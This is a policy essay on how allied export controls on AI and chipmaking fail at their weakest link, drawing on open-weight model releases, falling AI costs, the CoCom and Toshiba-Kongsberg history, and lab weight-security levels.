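The weak link in this case was the delay between the Dutch agreeing to the policy and changing their rules. Until the rules changed, the control on those machines was only as strict as the old Dutch rules. The new rules could not undo the purchases, and a lithography machine lasts for years. The episode also shows that an inferior substitute can still be useful. Multi-patterning takes extra steps, but a buyer with no better option may accept them.

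The structure of a chip factory works in the allies' favour, because a factory needs many kinds of machine and can't run if an essential kind is missing. Suppose that lithography machines have one supplier, whose strictness is 9, and that etching machines have three suppliers, with strictness of 8, 7 and 3. The laxest supplier decides how hard it is to get each kind, so lithography is protected at 9 and etching at 3. But the factory needs both, so the protection against a complete factory is 9, the larger of the two. In general, it is

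max over essential kinds of machine (min over suppliers of that kind)

The coalition therefore needs all the suppliers of at least one irreplaceable kind of machine to be strict, but it doesn't need every ally to be strict about everything. Relying on only one kind would be risky because engineers may find a way to do without it, as multi-patterning shows. Just Security favours coordinating controls on the chemicals that chip factories use as well, which would give the allies a second barrier if the first failed.

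### What outsiders can supply

So far the adversary has had to get what it wants from the coalition. If it can also go elsewhere, it will use whichever source is easiest. Let z be the difficulty of getting an equivalent from an outside supplier, measured on the same scale as the allies' efforts. Where the weakest-link rule applies, the allies' protection becomes

X = min(x₁, ..., xₙ, z)

The outsider has the same effect as one more ally that the others can't inspect and may not be able to persuade. In the earlier example with stakes of 12, 6 and 2, any effort above 1 would be wasted if z were 1. The best total payoff would drop from 66.7 to 18.5, and paying the third ally to do more would achieve nothing.

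When a developer publishes a model's weights, z falls to almost nothing for everything that model can do. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights in November. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55 at launch. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. Willison wrote that no open or soon-to-be-open model had come so close to the frontier before. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also strong at software-security work, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

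The gap soon widened again, as American companies released stronger models in November. By 4 December the best closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The time open models take to match a closed model's score is a better guide to how long secrecy lasts than the gap in points. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by that measure on 3 December. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

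Benchmarks can mislead, however. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that judging all models by one set of tests is a mistake because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". They still concluded in August that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Benchmark comparisons also leave out models that the leading companies have not released, so the coalition's lead is probably longer than three or four months.

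Some outside supply comes from inside the allied countries. Raschka also lists Amazon Ergo, an open model from an American company, at 177 days behind. The US government could perhaps forbid such releases. But Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that a ban would mainly send users to Chinese models, which already account for 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The formula predicts this result when a second outsider offers much the same thing.

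Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, considers it unlikely that Chinese developers will keep making their most powerful models freely downloadable. If they stop, criminals and small states will find it harder to get a model near the frontier, and the allies' own precautions will matter more. Models that are already public would stay public, and the Chinese government would still have access to what Chinese companies build.

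For weights, then, the coalition is mostly protecting a lead, so any single theft matters less. At a risk of 23% a year, the chance that somebody steals a particular model within 93 days is only about 6.5%, and the thief gains three months at most. A thief who stays inside a careless holder's network is more dangerous, because he can copy each new model as it arrives and erase the lead until someone notices him.

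The lead in chipmaking equipment is more durable. Just Security is sceptical of controls on AI in general but accepts that controls on this equipment still raise China's costs and slow it down.

### How falling costs weaken controls

A capability gets cheaper to reproduce once somebody has shown that it is possible, even if no ally is careless and no outsider publishes anything. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, models how this affects a group of governments trying to keep a dangerous capability from actors they don't trust.

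In Sytsma's framework, each actor weighs the capability's value to it against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, so governments must hold back a growing number of actors they are unwilling to let have it. The controls fail if this takes more effort than the governments can sustain.

This can happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten actors find a capability worth its present cost, and that every tenfold fall in cost multiplies their number by ten. The coalition trusts five of them and has enough inspectors to hold back 200 others. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the coalition must hold back 5 actors today, 95 in a year and 995 in two years. After about 16 months there are too many for its inspectors, even though no ally has relaxed its rules.

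The allies could make the capability more expensive, for instance by restricting chips or cloud access. Doubling the cost for everyone would let the inspectors keep up for about another three and a half months. Hiring twice as many inspectors would add about the same amount of time.

Sytsma finds that measures that raise the cost of a capability work on actors for whom it is barely worth buying. A state that values the capability at a hundred times its price will still buy it if the price doubles. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. For example, if everyone who wants the capability has to rent chips from the same ten cloud companies, inspectors can check those companies instead of every customer.

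Falling costs don't make failure certain. According to Sytsma, failure requires several conditions to hold at once, and policy can influence most of them. In the invented example, the coalition would also be safe if no more than 200 untrusted actors ever wanted the capability, however cheap it became.

The fall in costs is easier to measure for running a model than for building one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

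In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest when models first reach it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The cost of a newly dangerous capability may therefore fall fastest when the allies are least ready for it.

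*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a slower decline, with the price of a given level of benchmark performance falling by a factor of five to ten each year.

Both estimates concern the cost of running models, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) makes clear for the 13-fold figure. They apply to someone who has already stolen, downloaded or rented a model. A company may also cut its prices to win customers, which doesn't make its technology easier to copy.

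An adversary that has to train its own model faces a different cost, for which the evidence is older. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) reports that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. The price therefore fell by a factor of about 3.2 per year. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3.

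These rates give a rough idea of how much time a control can buy. If costs fall g-fold a year and a control multiplies an adversary's cost by m, the adversary can afford the capability later by

log m / log g years

| Yearly fall in cost | Delay if a control doubles the cost | Delay if a control raises it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (running a model, Roodman and Bye) | 3 months | 11 months |
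| 5-fold (running a model, low estimate from Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 months | 17 months |
| 3.2-fold (training, from the GPT-3 example) | 7 months | 24 months |

The delay depends only on the factor by which the control multiplies the cost, not on the capability's original cost. A control that doubles the cost has to double it again to add the same delay a second time. The formula assumes money is the only obstacle, so it does not cover a machine that nobody will sell at any price.

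### What the allies can do with a delay

A delay of a few months may be worth the inspectors and lost sales it requires of an alliance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that controls on computing power may influence when capabilities spread and to whom, but not whether they spread, and that society will need to use the time to prepare. Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. While only a few companies have a capability, everyone else can see what bad actors will soon be able to do and build defences against it.

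This argument is strongest where the defence is known and can be completed. For example, replacements already exist for the cryptography in which Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in early December, and both firms plan to adopt them by the first half of 2027. If an open model could find the same weaknesses 93 days after the announcement, attackers would have it in early March 2027; if it took 177 days, they would have it in late May. Either date could come before the two firms have finished, let alone slower organisations. The real margin is probably longer, because the companies found the weaknesses with unreleased models, and an open model that matches those on general tests may not match them at breaking codes. Even so, a few extra months could give a bank time to replace its cryptography before somebody can break it.

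For other dangers there may be no replacement to install. Sytsma suggests using the time to guard whatever else an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. For a biological weapon, this might include made-to-order DNA. The allies would then be controlling something that does not get 13 times cheaper every year, but they would still face the weakest-link problem, because a supplier in one country that shipped such DNA without checking the customer could undo the checks everywhere else.

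A delay can also be wasted if defenders can't use the most capable models, because they then learn little about what is coming. A control that keeps a model from attackers may keep it from defenders too. In June 2026, a US government order took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). During that time, a hospital that wanted to use one of them to search its own software for flaws could not.

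## How Cold War allies broke their shared export controls

For 45 years, any member of CoCom could sell what all of them had agreed to withhold, and the countries guarding AI now have the same problem. Game theorists call breaking a shared agreement "defection". Among allies, the term also has to cover bending a control or failing to enforce it, because the adversary still gets the goods, even if the ally means no harm.

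### A club without a treaty

CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. By 1953 Japan and most of the rest of NATO had joined. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the members had a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow rules that all of them had approved. They signed no treaty and probably never had even a written understanding. Several governments preferred an informal arrangement. German officials told OTA that a formal organisation would probably collapse because the French in particular would not acknowledge it in public.

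The members kept common lists of goods whose sale they restricted. They argued little about weapons and nuclear materials and mostly about "dual-use" goods, civilian products with military uses, such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. They embargoed the most sensitive of these, set quotas for others, and only monitored and reported their sales of the rest. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by mid-1958, then rose again and stayed near 150 for most of the next two decades.

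If a firm wanted to sell an embargoed item, its government had to ask the others for an exception. Delegates met every week to consider these requests, and one objection was enough to block a sale. But each member enforced the controls itself. CoCom had no power to punish anyone and had a permanent staff of about a dozen, according to Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*. In 1987 Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. Norway exported far less, so the difference in care was smaller than the difference in staffing.

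Refusing to sell also cost some members more than others. According to Wrubel, trade with the East made up 1.7 percent of American exports but 2 to 6 percent of the total trade of the larger European countries. The members did not all feel equally threatened, either. Some West German officials believed that without CoCom the Japanese would be less vigilant about sales to Eastern Europe, which was too far away to worry Tokyo. American aid helped hold the group together at first, but by 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid.

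Sales brought to Paris needed unanimous approval, so the strictest ally could block them. But each government decided for itself which sales to bring, so it could apply its own standard by selling without asking. Suppose that three allies' standards of strictness are 8, 6 and 1. The protection is 8 if the laxest ally asks permission before it sells something, but 1 if it sells without asking.

Members rarely defied a CoCom refusal openly. A State Department official told OTA that governments had invoked a "national interest" right to go ahead anyway about 12 times in 30 years. Far more often, awkward cases never came before CoCom.

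### Britain leaves the China list

During the Korean War the allies set up a second committee, ChinCom, to run tighter export controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Officials called the gap between the two lists the "China differential", and it outlasted the fighting. By December 1955 Britain was planning to take goods off the China list on its own. American Secretary of State Dulles warned British Foreign Secretary Harold Macmillan that unilateral action would bring "a collapse of the entire cooperative structure" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*), and Britain held off.

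British exporters kept pressing for looser controls. In April 1957 the British ambassador in Washington reported in *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary* that more than 100 members of Parliament from both sides had backed a motion deploring the harm to British trade. That month the United States offered to ease the China controls while proposing tighter ones on the Soviet bloc, according to *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*. Britain had already told Dulles that simply moving items from the China list to the Soviet list would not win general acceptance.

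ChinCom met in Paris on 17 May and failed to agree, a minister told the House of Commons three days later (Hansard, 1957). On 30 May the Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that Britain would now use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc, and predicted that most of the other members would follow (Hansard, 1957). The differential ended that year.

Britain gave notice, explained itself in Parliament and kept every control that applied to the Soviet Union. Its departure may also have cost the allies little security. The British government thought it farcical that goods could go to Russia but not to China, according to Press' *Trade with China* (1957). Moscow and Beijing were allies at the time, so the Soviet Union could pass on what it bought. If it did so freely, the protection against China was

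min(strictness of the China list, strictness of the Soviet list)

and the extra strictness towards China cost exporters money without keeping much from anyone. The argument has a gap, since passing goods on took time and Moscow might have wanted to keep them. But President Eisenhower came close to accepting it. He said at a news conference on 5 June that he did not see much advantage in the United States keeping the differential.

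The collapse that Dulles had feared did not happen. *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, written in June, describes the split as seeming to have stirred up little trouble in Congress or the press. CoCom lasted for another 37 years. In van Huyck's experiments one low choice could start a slide to the bottom, but CoCom's members lowered their controls by only one step. They may have stopped there because the Soviet list was a ready-made standard that all of them already applied.

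The United States kept a total embargo on China until April 1971, nearly 14 years after its allies had relaxed theirs, according to Gong's *Computers for China* (2025). In the weakest-link model, the extra strictness was wasted, but it cost little. Many American business people asked for a review after 1957 but could not overcome political opposition, and the Chinese market offered too little to make them press hard, according to Huang's *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s*. An embargo can also please voters or express disapproval, whatever the allies do.

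The United States eventually lowered its own restrictions. In April 1969 the State Department argued that lowering them to CoCom's level would let American companies compete with European and Japanese ones and remove a source of friction with allies. Gong treats this as President Nixon's secondary motive, after better relations with Beijing.

### Selling by permission

As relations between the superpowers eased during the détente of the 1970s, CoCom's members sold more and more under exceptions. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, unadjusted for inflation. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, puts the number of exceptions in the thousands a year, though OTA published lower counts.

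| Year | Requests | Of which American | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 125 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 130 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 137 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 220 |

Over these four years the members refused fewer than 2 percent of requests. The United States caused almost every refusal, and it objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977. It was also the biggest applicant. OTA found this ironic but suggested an innocent reason: American firms led the world in computers, which made up 63 percent of the value of approved exceptions in 1977.

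Some Europeans suspected Washington of stalling their firms' requests while American firms closed the deals, partly because other members waited longer for decisions than the United States did. In the figures for 1976 and 1977, 16 percent of other members' requests were still pending, against 8 percent of American ones. Disorganization is at least as likely an explanation for the delays. When the US General Accounting Office examined 76 requests, it found that some of the American officials handling them did not know there were deadlines.

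The Nixon administration made an exception to let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, these machines probably helped the Soviets improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, the other members did too, and some began exporting without asking.

Wrubel describes an American company that lost a sale by following the rules. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, a toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused because the presses might help the Soviet aircraft industry, but it changed its mind when it learned that similar ones were available from France, and took the case to CoCom. Investigators found that the French had sold their presses to the Soviets without consulting CoCom. France never admitted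 this, so CoCom had no official reason to think the technology was already available, and it rejected Cyril Bath's application.

Gong describes members competing in the same way to sell computers to China, while cooperating in CoCom to approve one another's sales. The veto could still block sales of the most advanced goods. In 1972 a Japanese firm proposed that Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei take some computers to China as souvenirs of his visit. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval.

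It is debatable whether approved exceptions count as defection, since every member had consented. In the terms of the model, the allies together chose a lower common level of control. They might have done so because each expected the others to sell anyway, or because all of them felt less threatened and so had less at stake. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the members agreed to propose no more exceptions for it while the occupation lasted, according to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*. This suggests that the reduced sense of threat was the main cause, since an invasion would not by itself have made the allies trust each other more.

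The new policy applied only to sales that governments declared, which gave firms another reason to conceal illicit ones. Negotiations for the most notorious secret sale of the Cold War had already begun.

### The propeller machines

Submarines survive by being hard to hear, and much of their noise comes from the propeller. John Walker's spy ring, which passed US Navy secrets to Moscow, had warned the Soviets that the Americans were tracking their submarines by this noise. To make quieter propellers, the Soviets needed machines that could cut large curved blades very smoothly. A milling machine's "axes" are the independent directions in which it can move the tool or the metal, and more axes allow more complicated curves. CoCom barred the sale of machine tools with three or more axes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine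 made a nine-axis milling machine, the MBP-110.

In 1987 Time magazine described the findings of a New York law firm hired by Toshiba Corporation, which owned just over half of Toshiba Machine. The lawyers found that Toshiba Machine had refused a Soviet order for advanced milling machines in the mid-1970s, then watched in frustration as a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently filled it. When Soviet officials dropped new hints in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business".

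The deal began in 1980, when Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, which brought in its usual export broker, C. Itoh, so that the sale would look routine to Japanese officials. Kongsberg Trade, part of a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, agreed to supply its NC-2000 computer controllers to guide the machines, along with the software for designing propellers.

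In 1981 the parties signed five contracts covering four machines for $17.4 million, the controllers, servicing, spare parts and a finder's fee for Wako Koeki. Each machine stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across.

Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting the TDP 70/110, a model that did not appear in its sales brochures. It said the machine had two axes instead of nine and named an electric power utility in Leningrad as the user. The ministry's inspectors did not question the application, and no Japanese official noticed that the machines shipped were not the ones on the permit. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were for a less capable machine. Each government relied on the exporter's description when it licensed its part of a banned system.

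The buyers installed the machines at a Leningrad shipyard. Engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips there over 18 months to help, and Soviet engineers went to Japan to see the machines tested. According to Time, Toshiba Machine's staff showed the visitors the simple functions during working hours and the rest after everyone else had gone home. Four smaller five-axis machines, disguised as drilling equipment, followed for $10.7 million. Some American officials later concluded that the Soviets had used the smaller machines for submarine propellers and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers.

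Accounts of the discovery differ, though both could be true. Japanese officials said that in December 1985 Wako Koeki's Moscow manager threatened to expose the sales unless somebody paid him, and wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had inferred the sales from a series of clues.

*The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA analyst who worked on the case, recounts what followed. Washington complained to Tokyo in 1986, and Tokyo denied the allegations. When Washington complained again in December, Tokyo rejected the complaint using information supplied by Toshiba. In January 1987 the Americans announced their evidence at a high-level CoCom meeting. Norway soon began a serious investigation and admitted violations, but Japan did not do so until mid-1987, after newspapers had reported the story. By then six years had passed since the contracts, and Toshiba Machine's employees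 had burned documents in the factory furnaces.

Other allied firms besides Toshiba Machine came under suspicion of breaking the export controls. In October 1987 Norwegian police reported that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controllers over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The police named Ratier-Forest in France, three firms in West Germany, and one each in Italy, Britain and Japan. They also found signs that American firms had broken the rules, but would not give details. The police report was not based on convictions. The police were also investigating a company owned by the Norwegian state, and trade ministry officials had destroyed many of the documents.

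If the report was right, firms in at least six CoCom countries were selling the same kind of equipment, so CoCom had more than one weak link. If only one of the countries that built the machines had enforced the controls strictly, the Soviets could still have bought from the others. Norway was in a different position because the sales depended on Norwegian controllers. If the Soviets could not get comparable controllers elsewhere, Norway could have stopped most of this trade by itself, as the Dutch can with the most advanced lithography machines.

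### Why Toshiba Machine changed its mind

In the weakest-link model, an ally's best reply to a careless partner is to become equally careless. Toshiba Machine's behaviour looks like an example, since it refused to sell when it thought refusing would keep the machines from the Soviets, and sold after a French firm's sale had shown that it wouldn't. But ordinary commercial rivalry could also explain the change, because Toshiba Machine had seen a competitor take a multimillion-dollar order and may have wanted the next one.

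The company's first refusal offers one way to tell the two apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sale would bring a profit of 3 and that the company expected a penalty of 2, allowing for the chance of getting caught. A company that cared only about money would have sold in the mid-1970s, when it knew of no rival willing to sell and could have charged more. If it also counted the harm to its country's security as a loss of 2, it would have refused, because 3 is less than the combined 4. Once it believed that the French had made its refusal pointless, it would stop counting that loss and sell, because 3 is more than 2.

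Another possible explanation involves no concern for security. The company might at first have expected a penalty of 4, then lowered its estimate to 2 after seeing the French firm go unpunished. The evidence cannot rule this out. Toshiba Machine went to great lengths to hide the sale, so it still expected some penalty, but that fits both accounts. The story of the earlier refusal also comes from lawyers paid by Toshiba Corporation, which had an interest in showing that someone else had started it. However, the Norwegian police also named the French firm.

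Either way, the adjustment happened inside a company. The Japanese government had not relaxed its controls and apparently believed they were working. This is a weakness in any model that treats an ally as a single decision-maker weighing its costs against its own security, because a government with a high stake in containment may still have firms that act as if they had none. Toshiba Machine stood to collect the $28 million for all eight machines, while Japan and its allies would bear the harm, which the Pentagon put at $1 billion or more.

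*Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the French government itself gave three reasons for letting France's sale go ahead: the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits, détente had been "in vogue", and CoCom "did not work very well". Only the third reason fits downward adjustment, because it implies that other members were not keeping the rules either. The first two are reasons for wanting looser controls whatever other members did.

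French officials told OTA that commercial rivalry was widespread in CoCom, with members blocking one another's sales of products they could not yet make themselves and changing their position once they could. But they also thought that rivalry kept firms from selling their best technology to the Soviets, for fear of creating a competitor. German officials said much the same. OTA was not convinced that this self-interest always protected even the firms' own industries. It also gave Toshiba little reason to withhold a propeller mill from a naval shipyard, which was unlikely to threaten its sales.

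The Toshiba case is the best evidence of downward adjustment among these episodes, but it is ambiguous. Britain left the China list because of its exporters, and the exceptions of the 1970s followed the easing of tension. Other members' behaviour served mostly as an excuse, or as a sign of what a firm could get away with.

### What the leaks cost

In its best-known estimate of the damage, the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If that is right, Soviet industry made about 16 years' worth of American progress in ten years. The estimate drew on documents from a Soviet double agent, code-named Farewell, who had given French intelligence the Soviets' list of Western technology to acquire.

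Careless allies were only partly to blame for the Soviets' acquisition of Western technology. The CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had, partly by spying on American companies at home and abroad. Some of these operations needed a bribed customs officer or a willing middleman, but stricter allies could not have stopped all of them. The size of the lead over the Soviets was also uncertain. In 1978 the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated it at only two to five years in electronics and said the controls had contributed to it.

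Estimates of the harm from the propeller machines vary even more. One Pentagon official told reporters that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many people in the Defense Department were using the affair to argue for more money for submarines, which gave them a reason to prefer high estimates. The Soviets had also made their own submarine advances, and nobody has convincingly separated the effect of those advances from that of the machines. Even at $1 billion, the harm was about 36 times the price of the machines.

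CoCom's overall effect also depends on whatever it did keep from the Soviets despite these losses. Philip Hanson, who wrote what *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls the authoritative study of Soviet acquisitions, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay that development. His caution seems right, since nobody can observe what the Soviets would have built without the embargo, and the West was pulling ahead for other reasons as well.

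The Soviet economy made poor use of the Western technology it obtained. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory, the West had newer technology. Hanson found that managers in the chemical industry stayed dependent on their foreign suppliers. At one plant, they made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe Soviet agencies bidding against one another for the same equipment. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM computer.

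This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's estimate, because an economy that could not absorb technology should not have cut the American lead by six years in a decade. The explanation is partly that the Soviet military had priority for money, equipment and talented engineers, and innovated reasonably well. The problem was mainly that new technology did not spread between the military and the civilian economy. A machine that went straight to a naval shipyard could therefore do far more harm than one that went to a chemical plant.

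### Whether one willing seller was enough

Galeev and Sastry judge that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", although its members overlooked most evasions. In 1979, OTA also credited it with "reasonable success". If they are right, the strict minimum rule is wrong for this kind of containment. Firms in half a dozen countries were willing to sell, so the smallest contribution was close to zero, and under that rule the embargo would hardly have delayed the Soviets. The more careful members' refusals must then have had some effect, perhaps by making equipment scarcer, more expensive or slower to arrive.

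An embargo on steel pipe gives a rough idea of how much export controls might achieve when only some allies enforce them. In November 1962 the United States persuaded NATO to stop selling the Soviet Union wide pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan sold pipe too, while the Soviets expanded their own production. According to OTA, the pipeline opened about a year late. That is a longer delay than the strict minimum rule would predict, but a small gain given the contracts German firms lost and the quarrel among allies that followed.

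The Soviets' return to Toshiba Machine supports the same conclusion. If the French machines had been just as good and available in any number, Tekmashimport would have had little reason to approach a company that had already refused. A second refusal might therefore have kept something from the Soviets, whatever the French had done. The Soviets may also simply have wanted more machines once they knew how easily the Americans could hear their submarines.

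*Hard Then, Harder Now* gives a less flattering account of CoCom. It argues that the Soviets had reasonable access to advanced Western technology through smuggling, spying and purchases in third countries, but fell behind because their economy could not use it. If so, the West's lead is little evidence that the careful members' refusals achieved anything, and the strict minimum rule could still be correct. One willing seller might have been enough to supply the technology, with the Soviet economy's inefficiency limiting the harm.

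Both accounts are partly true, and which one fits better depends on the goods. Eight milling machines could equip a shipyard, so a single lax country could do nearly all the damage. Computers were useful in large numbers, so each one that a careful member withheld left one fewer for the Soviet agencies competing for them. The same difference exists today between chipmaking machines and smuggled chips.

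The coalition guarding AI can't assume that its adversary will fail to use the technology it obtains. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Chinese firms are obtaining banned technology, absorbing it and innovating with it. Copied model weights are also easier to put to use than the Leningrad shipyard's machines were, because they are ready to run on any suitable chips. The shipyard had to install machines weighing hundreds of tonnes, with a year and a half of visits from foreign engineers, before it could get full use out of them.

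## Finding out which participant is the least careful

Until allied governments know which of them is the least careful, they can't tell whom to threaten or whom to help.

A visitor to a data centre can see guards and fences, but not whether an engineer has kept an extra copy of a model's weights somewhere else. Developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres.

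A theft of model weights can be hard to detect, because the thief copies them and leaves the original in place. Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to be careful, with a 1% chance of theft each year, or careless, with a 20% chance. If every theft were discovered, five years without one would lower the probability that the laboratory is careless from 50% to 26%. If only a quarter of thefts were discovered, five years without a discovered theft would lower it only to 44%.

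Known thefts can point to the wrong laboratory, because careful laboratories detect a larger share of their thefts. If a careful laboratory has a theft in 1% of years and detects 80% of thefts, it will discover one in 0.8% of years. If a careless laboratory has a theft in 20% of years but detects only 2% of them, it will discover one in 0.4% of years, so the careful laboratory would look twice as bad.

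Those who do discover a theft have reasons to keep quiet. A firm may fear losing customers, a government may fear pressure from its allies, and both may worry that an announcement will attract more thieves. Firms can also miss their own lapses for a long time. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use of its models.

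### What laboratories say about their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed a common scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts before defining the levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disloyal employees |
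| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

Each level includes everything the lower ones require. SL3 calls for two independent layers of defence, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought that SL3 would stop everybody, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

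A laboratory also has weak links of its own. RAND warns that extra spending on one kind of defence, such as blocking malicious software, doesn't make up for neglecting another, such as guarding the building. An inspector would therefore do better to grade a laboratory by its weakest kind of defence than by the average of them all.

So far the laboratories have mostly assessed their own security, and in different terms. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares what four developers had said by 2025. Google DeepMind reported that it had reached SL2, which the essay describes as credible but too low to prevent misuse of the models of the time. OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but didn't say which attackers it could stop. xAI claimed that it could stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state, which the essay treats as doubtful. Anthropic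 added an exclusion to its security standard just before the standard took effect, and according to the essay, it presumably couldn't have met the old version.

By 2026 the leading laboratories were at roughly SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. That February, Anthropic suggested in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a single company might be unable to go much higher, because protection against states would require help from national security agencies. In May, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gave a first version of detailed requirements for SL5, the top level.

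If these grades are right, a leading spy service could probably steal the weights from any of the laboratories, so it matters little against that adversary which one is the least careful. Against criminals, the difference between SL2 and SL3 could determine whether the weights leak. The coalition therefore has to specify the adversary before it can identify its weakest member.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators. None received more than a C+, and Mistral, the leading European company, came last with an F. But the index covers much besides theft, including harm to users and military work, so a low grade doesn't show that a company's weights are easy to steal. The index also found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits.

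Research methods are even harder to inspect than weights, because an inspector can't count the people who remember a method the way they can count copies of a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for research methods and notes that an employee can give some methods away in a brief conversation.

### Following the chips

Chips should be easier to watch, because they have serial numbers and somebody has to ship them. Smugglers get around this mainly with false paperwork. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of an American server maker, with diverting servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the group had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers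 in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States through Taiwan to the company, which had a shipping firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

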